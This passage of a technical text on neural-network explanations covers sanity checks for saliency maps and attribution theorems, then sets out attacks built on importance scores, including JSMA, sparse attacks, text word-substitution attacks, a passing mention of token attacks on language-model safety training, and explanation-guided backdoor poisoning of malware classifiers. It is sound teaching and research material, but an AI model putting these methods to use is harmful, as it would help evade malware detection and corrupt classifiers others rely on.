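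They proposed two tests. In the model parameter randomisation test, the researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down to the input, and recomputes the map after each replacement. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. In the data randomisation test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network until it has memorised them, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training set. This network can't have learned what a "3" looks like, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

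Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient method, failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight in the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU. In the two-pixel network, the gradient of the gap between the "bright" and "other" scores is (2, 6). Guided backpropagation discards the negative gradient arriving at h₂, the unit that supports "other", and gives (4, 4). This is the gradient of the "bright" score alone, so the map no longer shows that the left pixel also counts towards "other". Guided backpropagation still produces cleaner-looking maps of real photographs than the plain gradient.

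The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in the maps after randomising several blocks of layers. When they ignored the signs of the scores, the pixel rankings before and after randomisation were similar. When they included the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

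To see how signs can make such a difference, suppose three pixels score (0.8, −0.5, 0.1) before randomisation and (−0.7, 0.6, 0.1) afterwards. Ranking them by absolute value gives the same order in both maps, but ranking them by signed value reverses the order. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* later found the same drop in correlation for integrated gradients, and reported that methods that don't modify gradients during backpropagation are sensitive to randomisation.

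The bird remains visible because both methods multiply by the input. For a white digit on a black background, every black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the map always contains the shape of the digit. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient times input to remove much more of this shape when the weights are random.

The architecture can also produce outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random 3 × 3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the gradient map marks edges.

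### Objections to the randomisation tests

Nobody seems to dispute that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. The later criticism is about whether the tests measure that dependence properly.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make a good method fail a sanity check. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to it. Their saliency maps would then look alike even if the method described each network correctly.

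Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the image. In one task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label always came from the same group of classes, in this case the group containing "espresso". They trained a network to about 77% accuracy on these pairs. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both photographs for a random network, so it passed the test it had failed in the original experiments. The evidence is mostly example maps, but a few examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. They conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, because the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly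 argues that a failure may apply only to one combination of method, network and task.

A different problem is that noisy maps can score well. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using several measures, including the structural similarity index. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that random noise makes this index very low, because two independent noise patterns are uncorrelated. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore look highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why gradient maps did so well.

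Binder and colleagues also question whether a good explanation should change completely when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't respond to it either, so the lake should remain unimportant. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, the class scores were often similar before and after randomising a layer, so a faithful explanation should stay similar too.

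They compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, which blurs the highest-scoring regions and measures how the prediction changes. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did substantially better on the occlusion test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, reversing the earlier ranking. This reversal shows that the two tests measure different properties, but it doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is the better method, because occlusion has the problems described in the previous section.

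Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the randomisation test in two ways. Their first version reduces the effect of noise by averaging the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before the comparison. Gradient-based methods did worse than in the original test, and the gap between the best and worst methods shrank a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

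Their second version doesn't compare maps directly. It sorts the scores in each map into bins, measures how evenly they are spread using entropy, and calculates the relative increase when the whole network becomes random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the result is 0.25. A method that always returns noise gets about zero, because its maps are equally disordered in both cases. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best.

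Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of vision transformer and takes the low similarity after randomisation as evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. Given the objections, this conclusion is too strong, because a map that depends on the weights but describes their effect badly can also produce a low similarity.

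### One function, three kinds of answer

A small function shows how gradients, removal and activation maximisation can disagree even when every calculation is correct. Take three input elements between 0 and 1, and a unit that computes

a = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 0.2x₃

The first two elements are alternatives. The ReLU term disappears once they add up to at least 1, so either of them can do the job alone. The third adds a little on its own. At the input (1, 1, 0), the activation is 1. The importance scores for this input, with zero as the baseline wherever a method needs one, are:

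| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one element at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Removing x₁ and x₂ together lowers the activation from 1 to 0, so they matter as a pair. Removing either alone has no effect because the other is enough to keep the activation at 1. The two inputs are redundant, like "awful" and "dreadful" in the film review, and Shapley values again split the credit equally between them.

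The gradients for x₁ and x₂ are zero for a different reason. At (1, 1, 0) the two elements add up to 2, well past the point where the ReLU term becomes zero, so a small change to either has no effect. An element can be saturated in this way without being redundant. At (1, 0.2, 0) the gradient of x₁ is still zero, but removing x₁ now lowers the activation by 0.8, because x₂ is too small to replace it. Integrated gradients avoids the saturation at (1, 1, 0) by including inputs from the first half of the path, where x₁ and x₂ add up to less than 1 and both have a gradient of 1. SmoothGrad would need a lot of noise to reach such inputs.

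The third element, x₃, is absent, so every method with a zero baseline gives it a score of zero, just as a black pixel scores zero with a black baseline. Gradient times input also gives zero, because it multiplies the gradient by the element's value. The plain gradient shows that raising x₃ would raise the activation, which is useful to someone deciding what to add to the input. With a baseline of 1 for x₃, its removal score would be −0.2, meaning that its absence lowers the activation.

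Activation maximisation does not use the input (1, 1, 0). The highest possible activation is 1.2, which requires x₃ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ of at least 1. Many inputs satisfy this, including (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and the result depends on where the search starts. Gradient ascent in small steps from (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) raises x₁ and x₂ quickly to 0.5, where they stop, while x₃ keeps rising to 1. If we display (0.5, 0.5, 1) as an image, x₃ is the brightest pixel, although it can change the activation by only 0.2 and the other two can change it by 1.

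The three kinds of method differ as follows.

| | Activation maximisation | Removal-based importance | Gradient-based importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The whole input | The presence of chosen elements | Each element, by a tiny amount |
| What stays fixed | The weights and the choice of unit | The weights and, for a single removal, the other elements | The weights and the rest of the input |
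| Needs a real input? | No, if it synthesises an image | Yes | Yes |
| Question answered | Which input excites this unit most? | What changes if these elements are missing? | What changes if this element moves slightly? |
| What can mislead | The prior, and other inputs that excite the unit | Redundancy, absent elements and unfamiliar stand-ins | Saturation, noise and large changes |

Integrated gradients falls between the last two columns because it uses gradients but adds them up over a large change, from the baseline to the input.

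Researchers who apply several methods to one network need to keep these questions separate. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) first changed single pixels in images of aeroplanes and measured the effect on successive blocks of a convolutional network. Edges and corners had the largest effect in the first block. The maps for the three colour channels differed noticeably in that block but looked much alike in the fourth. They felt they could draw few firm conclusions from the maps, and turned to activation maximisation to find out what individual units respond to.

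Part of the difficulty may come from their measure, which compares the length of a block's activation vector before and after the change. If two activations go from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the length is 5 both times and the measured sensitivity is zero, even though both units have changed.

### Finding a region that an attack has changed

With a function this small, we can check every importance score by hand. For a photograph, nobody knows the correct scores, so some researchers create cases where they know at least part of the answer. They change one region of an image with an adversarial attack until the network gives the wrong label, then check whether an importance method highlights that region.

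Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, did this with 112 of their own photographs and the image classifier Inception v3. They divided each photograph into regions by colour and tried to make the network classify it as a "wolf spider" by changing only one region at a time. This produced 608 successful attacks. They then compared the most important pixels according to each method with the pixels in the attacked region, dividing the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one.

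All three methods tested did better than choosing pixels at random. LIME did best, with an average rank of 1.36 out of 3, followed by guided backpropagation with 2.06 and the plain gradient with 2.58. The plain gradient's last place is a little surprising, since the attack itself followed gradients.

LIME may have had an advantage, because it scores connected patches of the image and the attacks changed connected regions. Hoedt, Praher and colleagues raised this objection in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (2022) and designed a different test. They attacked the whole image, divided it into segments, and averaged the absolute pixel scores within each segment so that gradient-based methods also scored patches. Then they applied the attack to only the three highest-scoring segments of the original image. If those segments were responsible for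 the wrong label, this partial attack should also change the network's prediction.

They tested 13 methods on five image classifiers. The table gives the percentage of images whose label the partial attack changed when the segments followed the colours and shapes in the image.

| Network | LIME | Integrated gradients | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 69 | 52 | 58 | 60 |
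| VGG16 | 55 | 41 | 41 | 49 |
| ResNet-50 | 45 | 27 | 27 | 36 |
| DenseNet161 | 38 | 22 | 23 | 19 |
| Inception v3 | 41 | 28 | 27 | 28 |

LIME again did best, but on the three most accurate networks its top three segments changed the label less than half the time. The label changed much less often when Hoedt and colleagues used 16 equal squares instead of roughly 11 irregular segments, partly because three squares cover less of the image than three irregular segments. When they compared equal percentages of segments, LIME still did better with irregular segments, but integrated gradients and the gradient did better with squares.

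They also compared the methods with a simple baseline that chooses the segments the attack changed most. On images, the importance methods generally did at least as well as this baseline. On a system that detects singing in music recordings, LIME did worse than the baseline for almost every number of segments. LIME's top three segments were enough to change the prediction in only 32% of cases where the attack had hidden singing, and 41% where it had made the system detect singing that wasn't there.

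A partial attack may fail because the original attack needed many small changes across the whole image, so Hoedt and colleagues also looked at cases where changing a single segment was enough. Even then, LIME identified the right segment in fewer than half of the recordings, and the methods they tested on Inception v3 usually missed it too.

These results suggest that importance maps are unreliable for locating an attack. They are weaker evidence that the scores are wrong, because the part of the input that changed the prediction need not be the most important part. Suppose a classifier uses the three-element function above and gives a different label when a exceeds 1.1. An attacker who changes the input from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1) raises a from 1 to 1.2 and changes the label. The attack altered only x₃, but integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the altered input scores of (0.5,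 0.5, 0.2), which rank x₃ last.

This answer correctly explains how a got from 0 to 1.2, but not why it went from 1 to 1.2. With the original input as the baseline, integrated gradients gives (0, 0, 0.2) and finds the altered element, but someone inspecting a suspicious image won't usually have the original. Göpfert and colleagues mention the related problem that pixels outside the attacked region can still support the new label.

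### What complete scores cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this sort of mismatch affects a large family of methods. They consider someone who wants to know how a model responds to a limited change in one input element. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the chance of approval. The applicant sees only the importance scores and must choose between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls".

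Let specificity be the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate both for the least favourable model that fits each hypothesis. Their theorem is that, for any rule the applicant might use,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Ignoring the scores and flipping a coin gives one half for both, which satisfies this with equality, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

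The theorem has three main assumptions.

1. The importance method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each element, the score of an element depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.
2. The baseline includes values of the element outside the range of changes that the person is asking about.
3. The possible models include functions that behave in any specified way within that range and consist of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

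A single input element is enough to show why the theorem holds. Suppose its value is 0.7, the baseline is 0.2, and we want to know how the output changes between 0.6 and 0.8. Completeness requires the score to be f(0.7) − f(0.2). Suppose one model's output rises from 0.9 to 1.1 over that range, another's falls from 1.1 to 0.9, and both output 1 at 0.7. If we connect each with a straight line to an output of 0.5 at the baseline, both get a score of 0.5, although they respond in opposite directions to a small increase in the input. If we then change the first model's output at the baseline to 2, but leave it unchanged between 0.6 and 0.8, its score becomes −1.

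The score of 0.5 for x₁ in the three-element function is misleading in a similar way, since slightly lowering x₁ doesn't change the output. The theorem doesn't cover the similar-looking zero score for x₃, because the baseline for x₃ equals its actual value.

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to tell whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in an element. For larger changes, it fails for the reasons described above.

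The worst case might be rare in practice, as it might be for the theorem of Geirhos and colleagues about visualisations. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies. First, they analysed a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline and the input x = 1, the sign of any complete and linear score disagreed with the direction of the model's response between 25% and 50% of the time.

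Second, they trained networks on eight real datasets and tested the methods on two tasks: predicting whether raising an element would increase the output more than lowering it, and predicting whether the output was sensitive to the element at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

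The image results may be less general than they seem. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate element and usually changed it by up to a tenth of its range, whereas most people use saliency maps to identify regions. Scores that are useless for predicting the effect of changing one pixel could still be informative about a region, such as a dog's face.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. In the three-element function, five runs with x₃ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give outputs that rise steadily from 1 to 1.2, which answers the question about x₃ directly. Setting x₁ to the same five values gives an output of 1 every time. To lower the output, one would have to think of changing x₁ and x₂ together, and the number of such combinations grows quickly with the number of elements.

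## Attacks that use importance scores to choose what to change

An attacker who wants to change a prediction by altering only part of an input has to choose which part. Importance scores can guide this choice, but they usually measure something slightly different from how much altering an element would change the prediction. In the three-element function of the previous section, Shapley values and integrated gradients attributed the whole output to x₁ and x₂, yet removing either one alone had no effect. Attackers therefore adapt the scores to this purpose, or use them to narrow the search and then test each change on the model.

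### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

Papernot and colleagues designed the best-known early attack of this kind, which later researchers call the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It changes a few pixels by a large amount, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by a small amount. Papernot and colleagues expected this to help with inputs such as malware files, which are harder to alter freely than images.

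The attack first computes the derivative of every class output with respect to every input element. Papernot and colleagues call the resulting matrix the forward derivative (its usual name is the Jacobian):

J = [∂Fⱼ / ∂xᵢ]

Here Fⱼ is the output for class j. With ten classes and 784 pixels, the matrix contains 7,840 numbers. The calculation works forwards from the input, using the chain rule to get each layer's derivatives from those of the previous layer. Each row is the input gradient of one class, which backpropagation could also compute, and the new idea was how to combine the rows.

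An attacker can also use the derivatives to find vulnerable inputs. In the small AND network from the first section, the output jumps between x₂ = 0.37 and x₂ = 0.43, with an average slope of 14. Near (1, 0) the slope is small, so an attacker would need to change the input much more to get the same effect.

The next step is to build an adversarial saliency map, which scores each element for a target class t, the wrong answer the attacker wants. For a given element, let a be the derivative of the target's output, and let b be the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' outputs. If the attacker intends to increase elements, the score is

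S = a × |b| if a > 0 and b < 0

S = 0 otherwise

The first condition requires that increasing the element raises the target's output, and the second that it lowers the sum of the other outputs. An attacker who intends to decrease elements reverses the sign in both conditions.

The attack then runs in a loop:

1. Compute the forward derivative at the current input.
2. Use it to score the elements for the target class.
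3. Change the elements with the highest score by a fixed amount.
4. Stop if the model now gives the target class or if the number of changed elements has reached a limit. Otherwise, return to the first step.

This is a greedy search because it makes the change that looks best in each round and never goes back on an earlier one.

In practice, very few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues scored pairs. Suppose one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. The first fails the condition on b and the second fails the condition on a, so each scores zero. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which gives a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. The first pixel raises the target a lot and the second lowers the other classes a lot, which outweighs their small effects in the wrong direction. Larger groups might work even better, but the number to score rises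 quickly. An image of 784 pixels has about 307,000 pairs and 80 million triples.

Papernot and colleagues computed these derivatives before softmax, because softmax made some of them extreme and the maps less accurate. The two conditions also need raw scores because probabilities always add up to 1, so any rise in the target's probability equals the total fall in the others. With probabilities, b would always equal −a, and the second condition would add nothing.

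One weakness of the formula is that b gives all the other classes equal weight. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the target's score by 1 and the current class's score by 3, but lowers the remaining classes' scores by 10 in total. Then a = 1 and b = −7, so the pixel scores 7, even though brightening it puts the target further behind the class it has to overtake. The loop may make up for this choice in later rounds, but only by changing more pixels.

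### Scoring elements for a chosen wrong class

An ordinary saliency map scores pixels by their effect on the class the model predicted, while an adversarial saliency map scores them by how much changing them helps make the model predict a particular wrong class. The two maps can disagree even in the two-pixel network from the first section.

For the image (0.9, 0.6), the network's answer is "bright". The gradient of the "bright" score is (4, 4), so an ordinary saliency map shows two equally important pixels. The gradient of the "other" score is (2, −2). An attacker who wants "other" and plans to darken pixels needs a to be negative and b to be positive:

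| | a (score for "other") | b (score for "bright") | Adversarial score for darkening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pixel | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Right pixel | −2 | 4 | 8 |

Darkening the right pixel by 0.1 gives "other" a score of 1.8 and "bright" 1.6, so the attack succeeds. Darkening the left pixel by the same amount leaves "bright" ahead, 1.6 to 1.4. The attacker's map is correct here, while the ordinary map would have given no reason to prefer either pixel.

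The adversarial map also changes with the target. For example, brightening one pixel in a handwritten 7 might raise the score for 9 by 4, lower the score for 7 by 1 and lower the score for 1 by 2. If these are the only classes, the map gives the pixel a value of 4 × (1 + 2) = 12 when the attacker wants a 9, and zero when the attacker wants a 1. An ordinary importance map for the digit 7 would give the pixel the same value in both cases.

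### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on LeNet, a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. For each of 30,000 images, they tried to make the network see each of the other nine digits, for a total of 270,000 attacks. Each round turned two pixels fully white, and the attack stopped if it had changed 14.5% of the image without success. The network read the image as the chosen digit in 97.10% of attacks. Successful attacks changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784.

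Making pixels black instead of white worked only 64.7% of the time. When pixels could only be brightened, success also depended on the target digit. The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. This is probably because an attacker who can only add white can't erase the strokes that distinguish other digits from a 1.

The number of usable pixels partly predicted how hard an attack would be. Papernot and colleagues measured the share of zero entries in the first adversarial saliency map and called it the adversarial distance. Averaged over many images, this distance roughly tracked the difficulty of turning one digit into another.

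The altered digits contained visible speckles, so Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could still read them. Participants recruited online correctly read 95.3% of the original digits and about 90% of the altered digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed. Accuracy fell to 71% when more pixels had changed. Most of the successful attacks changed well under 14.29% of the pixels.

They also ran the attack on a completely black image. This is close to activation maximisation, because there is no original digit to disguise and the attack only adds what favours the target. The results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 were clearly recognisable, so at least some of the pixels chosen using the adversarial saliency maps were ones that people also associate with those digits.

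These results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from a small, undefended network and simple images, so an attacker might need to change more or less than 4% of a photograph.

### Changing fewer pixels without an importance map

Later sparse attacks, meaning attacks that change few elements, often find those elements by optimisation instead of ranking them first. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, introduced one called ATOS. It adjusts the whole image to produce the wrong class while paying a penalty for each pixel it changes. Counting changed pixels has no useful gradient, so ATOS uses a smooth substitute:

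penalty for a pixel = 1 − e^(−‖δ‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change to the pixel's three colour values taken together. If ‖δ‖ is 0.1 and σ is 1, the penalty is about 0.005. If σ is 0.02, the penalty is almost exactly 1. ATOS starts with a large σ and repeatedly shrinks it, so the total penalty gradually becomes a count of changed pixels.

Heshmati and colleagues compared ATOS with two other sparse attacks. PGD-ℓ₀ finds an attack that changes many pixels, then keeps only the largest changes. GSA-SCAD also starts with many changes and gradually removes them, but counts each colour value separately. The table gives the average number of pixels changed, first when any wrong class was enough and then when the attack had to produce the network's least likely class.

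| Attack | Small network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet152, ImageNet | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ₀ | 7 / 22 | 393 / 2,496 | 170 / 2,966 |
| GSA-SCAD | 15 / 38 | 503 / 1,338 | 142 / 520 |
| ATOS | 6 / 16 | 98 / 396 | 211 / 501 |

All three attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of images. 98 pixels is about 0.2% of an image of the usual 224 × 224 pixels. Heshmati and colleagues describe their pixel counts as consistently the lowest, but both rival attacks needed fewer pixels on the vision transformer when any wrong class counted as success. The comparison leaves out JSMA, so it doesn't directly measure progress since 2015.

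An attack that changes very few pixels usually has to change them a lot. When Heshmati and colleagues also penalised the largest change, the number of pixels ATOS had to alter to make the network predict any wrong class rose from 98 to 739 on ResNet152 and from 211 to 459 on the transformer. An attack that has to be hard to see must therefore spread smaller changes over more pixels.

ATOS can also penalise overlapping square windows instead of individual pixels, which aims to concentrate the changes in a few regions rather than minimise the number of pixels changed. On ResNet152, this version affected fewer windows than GSE, a competing structured attack (998 against 1,392), but changed more pixels (666 against 558).

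To judge whether these regions mattered to the network, Heshmati and colleagues used the adversarial saliency map as a test. They kept only the pixels that scored above a threshold in the map, and measured how much of the attack fell on them:

‖change on high-scoring pixels‖ / ‖whole change‖

If an attack changes two pixels by 3 and 4, and only the second has a high importance score, the result is 4/√(3² + 4²) = 0.8. Their attack scored higher on this measure than StrAttack, an earlier structured attack, on every network they examined. Their attack did not use the importance map to choose pixels, so this is some evidence that optimisation and importance scoring lead to similar parts of the image. But both depend on the network's gradients, so similar results are less surprising.

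### EG-Booster: correcting another attack's changes

Importance scores can also improve an existing attack. *EG-Booster* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) starts with the altered image from an ordinary attack and uses a removal-based method, such as LIME or SHAP, to explain the model's prediction for the original image. An element's score is positive if it supports the correct label and negative if it counts against it. EG-Booster uses these signs in two stages.

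In the first stage, EG-Booster restores the original values of elements with negative scores, since changing them is unlikely to help. If restoring an element would make a successful attack fail, EG-Booster keeps the change. If the image still gets the correct label after this stage, a second stage adds changes to elements with positive scores. It shrinks any change that would take the attack over its size limit.

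In one example, the fast gradient sign method had made a network classify a 9 as an 8. The first stage undid 7% of the pixel changes, and the network still classified the image as an 8. In another, the original attack had failed on a 7, but also changing a few supporting pixels made the network classify it as a 9. When the original attack fails, undoing useless changes first also leaves more of the limit for useful ones.

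Amich and Eshete applied the method to seven attacks, four white-box and three black-box. They report that it raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 28.78% on an undefended digit classifier, 6.23% on an undefended classifier of small photographs, and 5.41% on a network trained to resist attacks. The two smaller gains are probably a better guide to how much the method would help on harder problems.

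The sign of an element's importance score is only a rough guide to which changes help the attacker. Suppose the correct label's score is 4x₁ − 3x₂ and the image is (0.5, 0.5). With a black baseline, x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes −1.5. Brightening x₂ by 0.1 lowers the label's score by 0.3, which helps the attacker, but EG-Booster would try to undo this change because x₂ has a negative importance score. EG-Booster correctly identifies x₁ as a good element to change, since darkening it by 0.1 lowers the label's score by 0.4. But the positive sign doesn't show that x₁ should be darkened, and EG-Booster draws the new changes at random from those allowed.

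Running the model after each change corrects many of these mistakes, but some of the gains could then come from the extra attempts rather than the explanation. Running the same procedure with randomly assigned signs would separate the two effects.

A practical advantage of using only the signs is that an element's sign is less likely than its rank to change when LIME or SHAP scores vary between runs. Amich and Eshete repeated their attacks ten times and found that the predictions for the altered images were stable.

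### Spending a fixed budget

An attacker who can change every pixel, but only by a limited total amount, has to decide how to divide that amount across the image. A limit on each pixel prevents them from concentrating it all in one place. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, asked whether an importance map can help with this decision. They allowed an average change of 4/255 per colour value and a maximum of about 12/255 at each pixel, so an attacker who always used the maximum could change roughly a third of the image.

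Their map comes from the gradient of the correct class's score on the unaltered image. They scale it so that the average importance M is 1, then add a reward to the attack's objective, roughly

reward = Σ (Mᵢ − 1) × |δᵢ|

Suppose four pixels have importance 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the total change is limited to 4 units. Changing each pixel by one unit gives a reward of 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Changing the first by 2.5 units and each of the others by 0.5 gives 3.75 − 0.75 = 3. Without subtracting 1 from the importance, changes to unimportant pixels would also increase the reward. The attack can still alter a pixel with low importance if this helps enough, because the reward only discourages such changes.

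Shirian and Vadaei tested the method on ten networks trained for robustness and compared it with three standard gradient attacks, adapted to obey the same limits. The importance-guided attack had the highest success rate on every network, beating the best of the three by 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points. It used 19% to 30% of its budget on the most important tenth of the image, whereas the standard attacks used about 11% there, close to the 10% that an even spread would give.

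They also tested whether the importance map was responsible for the attack's success. The table gives percentage success rates for versions of the attack on one network per dataset.

| Map used for the reward | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 23.9 | 24.0 |
| Randomly shuffled | 14.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Reversed | 14.5 | 25.9 | 23.4 |
| Real | 19.6 | 37.9 | 36.8 |
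| Real, without subtracting 1 | 3.9 | 13.7 | 20.4 |

A random map accounts for roughly 30% to 45% of the improvement, even though it contains no information about which pixels matter. Distributing the budget unevenly is apparently useful in itself, perhaps because it stops the search from spreading small changes everywhere. The rest of the improvement comes from knowing which pixels to change. Without the random map as a control, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the importance scores.

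Concentrating more of the budget on important pixels doesn't always help. On CIFAR-10, strengthening the reward raised the success rate from 10.2% to a peak of 20.6%, but strengthening it further lowered the rate to 14.7%, even though it concentrated the budget more. The gradient at the original image becomes a less reliable guide as the image changes, so an attack that follows it too closely may miss better options.

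Shirian and Vadaei also say that their method isn't the strongest available. ℓ₁-APGD, a specialised attack adapted to the same limits, succeeded 33% of the time on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 18% for theirs. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 49% and 33%, and on ImageNet 69% and 36%. ℓ₁-APGD adjusts how many elements it changes during the search, whereas the importance map stays fixed. For an attacker who can keep computing gradients, a better search seems to help more than a map made in advance. The importance-guided attack also distorted the images more than the standard attacks, despite having the same total budget.

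### Attacks designed to transfer between models

An adversarial example built on a surrogate model may rely on peculiarities of that model and so fail on the target. Attackers can use importance scores to aim the attack at learned features in a middle layer, which the two models are more likely to share.

The attacker first scores each hidden unit in the surrogate by the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to that unit's activation. Let wₖ be this weight and Aₖ the activation of unit k. The attack then searches for an allowed change δ that makes the weighted sum as small as possible:

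minimise Σ wₖ × Aₖ(x + δ)

This lowers the activations of units that support the correct class and raises those of units that count against it. In the Grad-CAM example from the previous section, the ears channel has weight 0.5 and the grass channel has weight −0.25. If their total activations are 3 and 4, the weighted sum is 0.5. A change that reduces the ears to 1 and raises the grass to 6 lowers the sum to −1. The attacker never directly tries to change the surrogate's answer, so the attack should depend less on the surrogate's final layers.

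The weights can still reflect quirks of the surrogate. One remedy is to blank out random pixels in many copies of the image, compute the weights for each copy and average them. Weights that depend on the object should be similar in most copies, while accidental ones should partly cancel, much as noise does in SmoothGrad.

All this assumes that the surrogate and the target rely on similar learned features. The experiments by Jain and colleagues on missing patches give mixed support for this assumption. LIME scores carried over from one vision transformer to a second copy, but hardly at all from a ResNet to a transformer. Those scores were for image patches rather than hidden units, so the evidence is indirect. Still, an attacker who knows the target's architecture would be wise to choose a surrogate with a similar one.

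### Ranking words by deletion

In text, an attacker has to replace whole words. The simplest way to choose them is by their removal scores, measured as how much the probability of the correct class falls when each word is removed.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" a 0.80 probability of being positive. Removing "superb" lowers the probability to 0.35, so that word scores 0.45. Removing "acting" lowers it to 0.76, for a score of 0.04, and removing "dull" raises it to 0.90, for a score of −0.10. The attacker starts with "superb", tries words with a similar meaning, and keeps the replacement that lowers the probability most. If the label hasn't changed, the attacker moves on to the word with the next-highest score.

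Ranking the words by importance saves queries, which matters to a black-box attacker. For a review of 20 words with ten possible replacements each, trying each replacement on its own takes 200 queries. Ranking the words takes 21 queries, one for each word and one for the original review. Trying ten replacements for each of the top three words takes another 30, for a total of 51. The saving depends on the ranking being right.

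Scores based on removing words can mislead an attacker. In the earlier film review, "awful" and "dreadful" both score zero because they are redundant, so the attacker may never try replacing them together. A high score shows that the classifier relies on a word, but not that a suitable replacement exists. Deleting "superb" removes the praise, but replacing it with "excellent" might hardly affect the classifier.

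An attacker with the model's weights can instead use gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement, as in the search for activation-maximising text. Some attacks on the safety training of language models choose tokens similarly.

### Choosing a trigger for poisoned training data

The attacks described so far change the model's input but not the model itself. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters the training data, and can use importance scores to help decide which input elements to include in the trigger.

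Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, studied this threat for programs that detect malicious files. Security companies train such classifiers partly on files that outsiders submit to shared databases. Independent antivirus programs supply the labels, so an attacker can't choose them. Severi and colleagues therefore assumed that the attacker would plant the trigger in harmless files, which would be correctly labelled as harmless. If the classifier learned to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is harmless, it could fail to detect malware containing the same trigger.

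The trigger covers only a few of a file's columns (its measured properties), and the rest still point towards malware. To outweigh them, the trigger needs high-leverage columns, which can have a large effect on the classifier's decision. Severi and colleagues looked for these by adding up each column's SHAP values over many files. Suppose one column has SHAP values of 2, −2, 2 and −2 in four files, and another has −1 in all four. The absolute values add up to 8 for the first column and 4 for the second, so the first has more influence overall. The signed values add up to 0 and −4, so the second points more consistently towards "harmless".

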